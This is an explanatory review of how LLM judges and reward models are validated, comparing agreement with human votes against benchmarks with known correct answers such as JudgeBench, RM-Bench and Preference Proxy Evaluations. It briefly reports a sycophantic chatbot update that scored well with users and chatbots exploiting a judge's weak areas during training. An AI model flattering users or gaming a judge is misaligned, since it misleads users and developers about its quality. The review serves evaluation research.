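Human votes take days to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge instead and validate it against existing votes. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), for example, treats Chatbot Arena votes as the ground truth when it compares several judges. A high score on such a test is often the main evidence that a judge is reliable.

### Three measures of agreement

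The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the judge and the voter choose the same answer. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with half of all decisive votes, so 70% agreement is only 20 points better than guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If $p_o$ is 70% and $p_e$ is 50%, kappa is 0.4, so the judge's agreement with human votes is 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

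Kappa corrects only for agreement by chance. If a judge and a voter both believe the same false claim, their agreement raises kappa as much as if both had recognized it as false. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that LLM judges share many errors. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These figures measure errors shared among judges, but judges may also share errors with voters, since chatbots learn partly from preference labels.

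The third measure is the correlation between the judge's ranking of a set of models and the voters' ranking of the same models.

### The source of the 80% figure

The claim that a strong judge agrees with people over 80% of the time comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4.

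The 58 voters, mostly graduate students, each earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Their instructions closely matched GPT-4's prompt, which listed accuracy among several qualities to consider and said not to let length influence the choice. They cast about 3,000 votes, and on some mathematics and reasoning questions they could see a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues also compared the judges with another 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, whose voters had no such help.

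GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. If its two verdicts conflicted, the researchers counted a tie. They calculated agreement in two ways. The first included ties, so random choices would agree 33% of the time. The second used only pairs on which both judges picked a winner, so random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
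|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the student voters | 66% | 85% |
| Two student voters | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and Arena voters | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and Arena voters | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and Arena voters | 53% | 84% |
| Vicuna-13B, trained on Arena votes, and Arena voters | 57% | 86% |

(The student figures are for the first question of each pair. Those for the follow-ups are similar.)

The "over 80%" claim refers to the right-hand column, which excludes ties. This removed 36% of the votes for GPT-4 and the students, who agreed on about two thirds of votes when ties were included. Kappa, calculated from the researchers' chance levels, is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them.

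GPT-4 agreed with the students slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't make it a better judge than they were. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people. A judge that predicts the majority's taste will therefore usually agree with voters more often than they agree with each other. The students agreed with their own majority 90% of the time, which the researchers give as the highest agreement any judge could have reached.

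The agreement rate also depends on which models wrote the answers. GPT-4 and the students agreed on about 70% of decisive votes between evenly matched models and on nearly 100% when one model was much stronger. LLaMA-13B had an average win rate of 2.1% on coding questions, which made many of its comparisons easy to judge. The same judge would agree with humans less often if the models were all about equally good.

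A model that is poor at mathematics can evidently learn to predict decisive votes almost as well as one that is much better at it. The researchers trained Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 20,000 Arena votes, and its agreement with human votes came within two percentage points of GPT-4's when they excluded ties. As a chatbot, Vicuna-13B had an average win rate of 18% on mathematics questions, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

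GPT-4 also made many mistakes when it judged answers to ten mathematics questions. It saw the answers in both orders and accepted a wrong one in 14 of the 20 cases. In one example, a customer bought books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 got the right total ($280) when it solved the problem alone, but as a judge it repeated a faulty sum and accepted $295. When it solved each question first and was then shown its own solution, it failed in only 3 of the 20 cases. This was a small test of an old model, but the same judge had agreed with the students on 85% of decisive votes.

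### How a judge that sees only style can score well

Agreement with human votes may depend little on correctness, as an invented example shows. Two models are each 90% accurate, so exactly one answer is right in 18% of pairs, as calculated in the first section. In those pairs, people choose the right answer 70% of the time, whatever its style. In the other 82%, they choose the better-styled answer 75% of the time. Style is unrelated to correctness, and there are no ties.

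A judge that looks only at style agrees with people on 75% of the second group. In the first group, it picks the right answer half the time, so it agrees with people on 50%. Its overall agreement rate is

$$0.82 \times 0.75 + 0.18 \times 0.50 = 70.5\%$$

Another judge always picks the right answer when there is exactly one, and otherwise follows style. It agrees with people on

$$0.82 \times 0.75 + 0.18 \times 0.70 = 74.1\%$$

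The table adds two more judges and a second human voter, who has the same probability of making each choice as the first but otherwise votes independently.

| Who is compared with a voter | Agreement when exactly one answer is right | Agreement on other pairs | Overall agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that follows style only | 50% | 75% | 70.5% | 0.41 |
| Judge that picks the right answer, otherwise style | 70% | 75% | 74.1% | 0.48 |
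| Judge that picks the wrong answer, otherwise style | 30% | 75% | 66.9% | 0.34 |
| Judge that picks the right answer, otherwise tosses a coin | 70% | 50% | 53.6% | 0.07 |
| Another voter | 58% | 62.5% | 61.7% | 0.23 |

The judge that ignores correctness and the judge that never gets it wrong differ by only 3.6 points in agreement with human votes. If each were tested on a separate sample of 859 votes, the sample size used for GPT-4's 85% figure, each result would have a margin of error of about 3 points. Kappa doesn't help much, because it rescales both figures in the same way.

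Even the judge that always picks the wrong answer agrees with people more often than people agree with each other. The judge that considers only correctness agrees with them far less often than the one that considers only style, because people choose mostly on style when the answers don't differ in correctness.

The result is even worse if voters tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the 30% of wrong choices all come from pairs in which a false claim fools every voter. A judge fooled by the same claims would agree with every vote in the first group and with 79.5% overall. The judge that always picks the right answer would stay at 74.1%, so the judge that makes the voters' mistakes would score higher.

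These numbers are invented, and real votes may depend more on correctness. If both models were only 60% accurate, exactly one answer would be right in 48% of pairs, and the first two judges would score 63.0% and 72.6%. The agreement rate separates them better in this case, but it still doesn't explain why either score is high or low. To find out, researchers need to score the judge separately on pairs where exactly one answer is right, using tests such as *JudgeBench* (2024).

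### Why matching a ranking is easier

A correlation between rankings is weaker evidence about a judge than agreement on individual pairs, because errors can average out. If a judge copies the human vote on 60% of pairs and reverses it on a random 40%, a model that wins 70% of human votes would win 54% of the judge's verdicts (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Models that win 60% and 50% of human votes would win 52% and 50% of the verdicts. The order stays the same, so with enough prompts the ranking correlation would be 1, even though the judge disagrees with the human vote on 40% of pairs.

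Systematic errors don't average out, but they may not change the ranking. If stronger models use more formatting, a judge that scores only formatting will still put many models in the right order.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval illustrates both the use and the limits of this measure. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the GPT-4 judge's verdicts on the benchmark's 805 prompts:

$$\text{log-odds}(m \text{ beats } b) = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x$$

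The first term compares the model $m$ with the baseline $b$. The second term adjusts for the difference in their answers' lengths, where $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer longer has little effect. The third term accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. Setting the second term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

The researchers use human votes only to compare the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, which means the typical gap between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. That is a useful improvement, though the evidence for it is not conclusive (p = 0.07).

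The unadjusted correlation of 0.94 was already high, even though one sentence in a model's instructions could move its unadjusted score by 41 points. A high correlation among existing models is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when a developer starts to optimise for the judge.

The adjusted version also has weaknesses. As a test, Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. These mostly useless answers had an unadjusted win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the length adjustment raised it to 25.9%. A safeguard in the final version reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

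GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large were also compared as judges of five models. They gave one older version of GPT-4 win rates of 30.2%, 20.5% and 34.3% respectively, but all three ranked the five models in the same order, so a ranking correlation would show no difference between them.

### Arena's automatic votes

In July 2026, Arena described AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional score before enough people have voted on them. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its votes. To score a new model, Arena has it answer real prompts from the platform, then uses the reward model to choose between its answers and those already collected from other models. Arena combines these simulated votes with human votes on other models and calculates the score in the usual way.

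To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored models released afterwards. The scores had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval also picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when the gap was more than 15. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of votes. AutoEval can detect such a small advantage because it averages over many comparisons, so its accuracy at comparing models doesn't show how well it predicts single votes.

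This is strong evidence that the reward model can forecast votes, because it could not have been trained on votes for the new models, whereas many judge studies use models that have been public for some time. But the reward model was both trained and tested on votes, so if voters overlook a kind of error, a model that predicts their votes accurately will also fail to penalize it.

Arena also reports that the reward model for text predicts human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges, including GPT-5. It says LLM judges have difficulty choosing because many prompts are hard and the competing answers are close. That is plausible, but some of the difference could come from pairs in which the LLM judge detected an error that the voter missed, because Arena's comparison counts those as failures of the LLM judge.

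Arena suggests that developers use AutoEval to shortlist models before a full live evaluation. This would help them choose the variant voters like best more quickly, so the earlier concern about selecting models for style also applies.

### Features that judges and voters weigh differently

Neither an agreement rate nor a correlation shows why a judge and voters disagree. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a statistical model to find out. It assumes that voters prefer one answer to the other with some strength $Z_h$, and that the judge's preference $Z_j$ follows theirs except for the influence of certain features:

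$$Z_j = \beta Z_h + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots$$

Each $X$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length. If $\gamma$ is positive, the judge favours that feature more than voters do. If $\gamma$ is zero, the judge gives the feature the weight we would expect from voters' preferences, which may still be large.

The researchers can't observe either preference directly. They calculate $Z_j$ from the probabilities that the judge assigns to its possible verdicts, then fit a regression that predicts the human votes from $Z_j$ and the features. They applied this method to six judges, using a sample of 5,000 single-message conversations from Chatbot Arena. They began with 47 features, some counted by software and others scored by a language model, and merged those that were closely correlated.

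On Chatbot Arena, three of the resulting features showed a statistically significant difference for every judge, and no other feature did for any judge.

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | Range across the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 |

When voters like two answers equally, having one standard deviation more bold text multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 chooses an answer by 1.28. Being one standard deviation longer multiplies those odds by 0.58.

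A judge can favour long answers and still favour them less than voters do. The result for length therefore need not contradict AlpacaEval, whose designers corrected for a judge that favoured long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. They think the two studies differ because theirs examines individual answers, while AlpacaEval's compares whole models.

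Random errors by the judges could also produce this result. If a judge valued length exactly as voters do but made many random mistakes, its verdicts would predict votes imperfectly, and knowing which answer is longer would improve the prediction. The judge would then appear to undervalue length, because the regression has no term for random error. The same could happen with creativity. The result for bold text is harder to explain this way, because random errors would make a judge seem to undervalue anything voters like, and voters slightly preferred bold text in Chatbot Arena's own regression. The judges therefore probably do overvalue bold text relative to voters.

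The researchers found no significant differences on technical prompts when they analyzed them separately. Judges and voters may agree more about what makes a technical answer good, but the smaller sample also made differences harder to detect. As with other regressions on votes, these associations are not necessarily causal.

If voters like length more than a judge does, the judge will agree with them more often once it rewards length more, even if it catches no additional errors. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between judges and people may reflect human biases. They argue that developers who want a judge to match human preferences should correct it relative to those preferences, since making it stop rewarding a feature that people also value could widen the gap.

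### Votes without a stable preference behind them

So far, the comparison has assumed that each vote records a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't, and that researchers should check this before treating labels as ground truth. They focus mainly on training, but say the argument also applies to model evaluation.

Some raters answer without having an opinion. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Other raters form a preference on the spot, based on whatever seems important at the time. Their choices contain some information, but could change with the wording or the order of the answers. A third group has stable preferences, which should stay the same despite such changes.

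In an analysis of two datasets, removing the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings changed the majority verdict on a response's harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any large group of annotators would probably change some narrow majorities, and judgments of harm are more contested than most choices between two answers, so this figure is not the share of labels that are meaningless.

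When people have no real preference, the effect on a judge's agreement rate depends on how they vote. If they choose at random, every judge will agree with half of those votes. With a fifth of all votes random, no judge could exceed 90% agreement, and the gap between the two judges in the invented example would shrink from 3.6 points to 2.9. Random votes therefore make it harder to tell judges apart but don't favour any of them.

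If people without a preference tend to choose the neater or longer answer, a judge with the same habit will agree with their votes more often. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency in their data was systematic rather than random, which makes this possibility more worrying.

Zheng and colleagues' study weakly suggests that some votes are easy to change. When a student disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed the student GPT-4's explanation. Students called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They may have had a weak preference at first, noticed something they had missed, or simply found the explanation persuasive.

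Arena votes may be less vulnerable than paid labels, because users write their own prompts, choose whether to vote and can declare a tie. Single votes can't confirm this, so researchers would have to show people the same pair again later and measure how often they repeat their choice. This would also show how much agreement is reasonable to expect from a judge.

### When preference is the right target

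One reply to these objections is that some judges are only meant to predict preferences. If a company wants to know which of two chatbots its customers will choose, the customers' votes are the outcome it cares about, even if they depend on length or tone. A judge that corrected for voters' factual mistakes would predict those votes less accurately.

Arena's AutoEval is one such case, and the choice of a reward model can be another. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how researchers trained chatbots with different reward models, collected 12,190 votes on the results, and checked which test scores best predicted the voters' ranking of the chatbots. Votes were a suitable standard because the aim was to train chatbots that people prefer.

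The reply is convincing as long as the use stays that narrow. Users may prefer an answer when they compare it with another but be dissatisfied after acting on it, and OpenAI's sycophantic update had also done well in user comparisons. A judge validated on votes may predict them very well but still be a poor choice for filtering false statements out of training data.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their judge combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single verdict, and recommended using it alongside capability benchmarks. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, apply a similar idea to reward models, testing them separately on human preferences and on answers whose correctness can be verified.

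## Judges tested on pairs with a known correct answer

Researchers can also test a judge without votes by giving it two answers, only one of which is right, and counting how often it picks that one. If a strong model wrote all the right answers and a weak model all the wrong ones, a judge could score well just by recognising the strong model's style, such as its layout. The better tests therefore take both answers from the same model, and some also vary the style on purpose.

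### JudgeBench: errors in answers of similar style

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each. The questions had known answers and came from college-level exams, logic puzzles, mathematics competitions and programming contests. The researchers dropped questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave them 350 pairs.

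One model wrote both answers, so they usually look alike. The researchers also removed answers that an automatic checker had rejected only because of their format. Otherwise, a judge could have identified the supposedly wrong answer by its odd format.

Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. It got credit if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. The table gives the share of pairs each judge got right. In every row except the first, the judge wrote its own answer to the question before comparing the two given answers.

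| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
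| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues test each pair in both orders, and a judge that tossed a coin each time would choose the right answer twice in only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o's 50.9% may therefore be better than chance, although they describe it as no better than random guessing. Chance level is 50% only for a judge that always chooses the same answer in both orders. If GPT-4o contradicted itself on 20% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 64% of the rest.

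Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't change their verdict and their chance level is 50%. Five of them scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. The researchers conclude that reward models are on a par with much more powerful language models, but the scoring rule may account for part of that parity.

The last three rows show models that reason before they answer. With more reasoning effort, o3-mini improved by 20 points on the reasoning pairs but by less than 5 on the knowledge pairs. This may be because more reasoning helps a model find faulty steps but doesn't give it facts it lacks.

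Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions itself and GPT-4o solved 54.6%, both close to their scores as judges. Coding was an exception, as Claude solved 88% of the programming problems but identified the working program in only 64% of the pairs. Predicting votes seems to need much less ability than judging correctness, given Vicuna-13B's high agreement rate.

Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs written by GPT-4o but only 44.8% on a second set of 270 pairs that it wrote itself. GPT-4o's score fell only from 56.6% on the first set to 53.9% on the second. A model is apparently worst at judging its own answers to questions it only sometimes gets right.

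The 80.9% was the highest score among models available by early 2025. Models have since become much better at solving such problems, so current judges would probably score higher.

### RM-Bench: the wrong answer in a richer style

JudgeBench keeps the styles of the two answers similar, so it doesn't show what a judge would do if the wrong answer looked better. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the style in *RM-Bench* and tested nearly 40 reward models on it.

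For general chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and inserted a factual error into a copy, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and used known solutions and software tests to pick a right one and a wrong one. For safety, the right answer either refuses a harmful request or helps with one that only sounds harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

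GPT-4o then produced each answer in three versions: a short summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Each correct version is compared with each incorrect version, giving nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
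| Right answer formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

An example from the paper resembles the Hard cell in the middle of the top row. The right answer explains in one sentence that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised the score to 4.66.

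The error therefore lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the extra seven words raised it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.18 gives a predicted 54% chance that people would prefer the longer, wrong answer. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so the 19-to-1 ratio doesn't show what is typical.

In the benchmark's chat pairs, the difference in style is much larger. Short right answers average 40 tokens, and formatted wrong answers average 489. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall score, chose the right answer in 80.0% of chat pairs when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the richer style, the model chose the right answer in only 33.9% of pairs, averaged over the three Hard cells, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

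The next table covers all four subjects. The last three reward models have 13 billion parameters each and differ mainly in their training data, a sample of 60,000 preferences from the source named.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
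| Trained on HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
| Trained on Stack Exchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to judges that learn from votes. When both answers had similar styles, the reward model trained on arena votes picked the correct one barely more often than chance. When the wrong answer had the richer style, the model picked it about 85% of the time. The model had evidently learned a lot about style from the votes and little about errors.

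This was a small model trained on a modest sample of old votes, though, and the training method mattered too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the chatbot's probabilities can then serve as rewards. A second 13-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO on the same source, reached 60.2% on Normal and 29.5% on Hard. Chandna and colleagues also found that a reward model based on Arena votes became much more accurate after they gave it the source text and a newer base model.

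A judge can score high on Hard without ignoring style. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests that it prefers plainer answers, a style preference that raises its Hard score. The gap between Easy and Hard better measures resistance to style, and the Normal score better measures error detection.

The overall averages can also mislead because they include safety, where one answer refuses and the other doesn't, so the two are easy to tell apart. Skywork averages 70.1% overall, but 95.7% on safety and 61.5% across the other three subjects. The style versions aren't perfectly controlled either. A summary can lose useful content or the sentence with the error, and the detailed wrong answers in the chat section are about 16% longer than the right ones.

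Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict the results of training. Across chatbots trained with four reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on mathematics, coding and safety tasks (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for an earlier benchmark, RewardBench. They call their result strong, but it depends on only four reward models, and they used Hard scores for mathematics and safety but Normal scores for code. Both RM-Bench and JudgeBench remain in use, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), which proposes a new reward-modelling method.

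### The same judges scored on votes and on correctness

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations to compare the two kinds of test directly. The first half contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 models. For the second half, four models each gave 32 answers per question to questions from five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. The researchers kept questions that the model got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. As in JudgeBench, both answers in a pair came from the same model.

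| Judge | Agrees with voters | Agrees when the shorter answer won | Picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 52.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 45.4% | 59% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 69% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 64% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 56% |
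| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 6.1% | 46% |

NaiveVerbosityModel appears to prefer the longer answer, judging by its name and results. It agreed with voters slightly more often than the OffsetBias reward model did, but it picked the right answer in only 46% of pairs, compared with 64% for OffsetBias. Agreement with votes was therefore a poor guide to correctness for these real judges, as it was for the invented ones. Length barely predicted correctness on four of the five benchmarks, and on coding the longer answer was right only 31% of the time.

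The two Claude rows show the same pattern within a single model. Claude picked the right answer 9 points more often with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer before comparing, than with the AlpacaEval prompt. Its agreement with voters rose by only 2 points. A developer who chose between the prompts by agreement with voters would see little of the improvement in correctness.

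### Which score predicted the result of training

Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The original model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They ranked the answers with each reward model and used DPO to train one copy to prefer the top-ranked answer over a lower-ranked one. The 12,190 votes that LMArena described were cast over six days in September 2024, when these nine chatbots competed with each other and with three unmodified models.

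A reward model's agreement with voters on individual pairs was the best predictor of how its chatbot scored. Correlations with chatbot scores, calculated from the published figures for the nine reward models, are about 0.71 for agreement with voters and 0.60 for correctness, or about 0.66 and 0.58 with style control. Nine models are too few to establish that either difference is real.

A reward model's ability to reproduce the voters' ranking of models predicted almost nothing about how well a chatbot trained with it would score. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as voters did (a Spearman correlation of 0.95), but it agreed with them on only 56.6% of pairs. The chatbot trained with it scored 1,173, compared with 1,178 for the untrained Llama. Training depends on judgments of individual answers, and a judge can get many of these wrong but still rank models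 well, probably because its errors average out.

The researchers also found that a reward model's results in its weaker prompt categories predicted training outcomes better than its average did. They suggest that the chatbot can exploit any weak area during training. The highest correlation they report for the weaker categories is 0.80, but they compared many measures on the same nine models, so this is probably an overestimate.

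The outcome in this experiment was human preference, so the experiment shows which test predicts whether voters will like the trained chatbot. Nobody measured whether the nine chatbots became more accurate, and the correctness score might have predicted that better.

Even for predicting popularity, both scores treat every wrong choice by a reward model as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is too coarse, because errors differ in how they affect training. For instance, an error about a kind of answer the chatbot almost never writes should matter less than one about its usual answers.

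### Judge preferences against measures of substance

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether chatbots that judges prefer are also better by other measures. They combined 19 existing benchmarks into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items with known answers and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared it with Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a GPT-4 judge rates a model's answers to 500 prompts against those of a fixed baseline.

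They say in their abstract that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of these three qualities. But in their comparison of eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, and correlations of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which are collections of tests with known answers. With eight models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, so eight models are too few to show that Arena-Hard is unrelated to the test scores, or even that it is less closely related to them than to human votes.

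A training experiment gives better evidence of a split. The researchers used DPO to further train three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each already trained on example conversations.

| First-stage training data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
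| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the three models, while world knowledge fell slightly for all of them. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety improved, clearly so for Magpie, so the judge's preferences didn't conflict with every measure of substance. But the judge's scores alone suggested much more progress than the other tests showed. All three models were small and used the same second-stage data, so larger models or other data could give a different result.

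Feuer and colleagues had the judge score answers on five criteria as well as overall, to find out what it was rewarding. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with a chatbot's overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

The researchers conclude that judges implicitly give style more weight than correctness. That is possible, but these figures are correlations, not weights, and the 0.881 correlation for correctness is also high. The 0.999 correlation for style suggests that the judges hardly distinguished style from overall quality, which may be a halo effect like the one in human ratings. The correctness scores also don't reflect errors that the judges missed.

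The researchers therefore also edited the answers of one chatbot, the Magpie model after DPO, and measured how much of its score it lost.

| Edit to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A chatbot with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained a false claim, and to below 2 if every answer had a sarcastic tone. The small penalty for errors is worrying and resembles the crowdworkers' mild reaction to inserted errors. But the edits differ greatly in size, since the sarcasm affects a whole answer and the error affects one fact. Compression may also have removed content. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a fairly weak model and may have missed many of the errors rather than detected them and given them little weight.

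SciStyleBench, a benchmark from August 2026, presents each of 600 scientific ideas in 15 styles. A judge that assessed only the idea should score all 15 versions about equally. No version is more correct than another, so the benchmark tests only resistance to style.

### Which claim each test supports

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with votes | The judge predicts votes | Whether it notices errors that voters miss |
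| JudgeBench, the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and RM-Bench's Normal score | The judge detects errors when the styles are similar | Whether it still does so when the wrong answer looks better |
| A small gap between RM-Bench's Easy and Hard scores | The judge resists length and Markdown | Whether it detects errors, or resists features such as tone |
| Stable scores across SciStyleBench's variants | The judge resists those styles | Whether it can tell a good idea from a bad one |

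A judge can pass one of these tests and fail another. A judge that gave every answer the same score would be unaffected by style but could not detect errors. For a judge that has to catch false statements in polished text, the most relevant evidence is a high Normal score on RM-Bench and a Hard score almost as high. None of the reward models in the table above has both.

Tests of the same ability can also give different results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest JudgeBench score of the five reward models tested there (64.3%), but it picked the right answer in only 56% of the correctness pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations. The two tests used different questions and answers from different models. A developer would therefore do best to test a judge on errors from the models and tasks it will be used on. Pairs with a known correct answer exist only where someone can check the answers,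 so they can't be used to validate a judge's choices between two poems or two pieces of personal advice.
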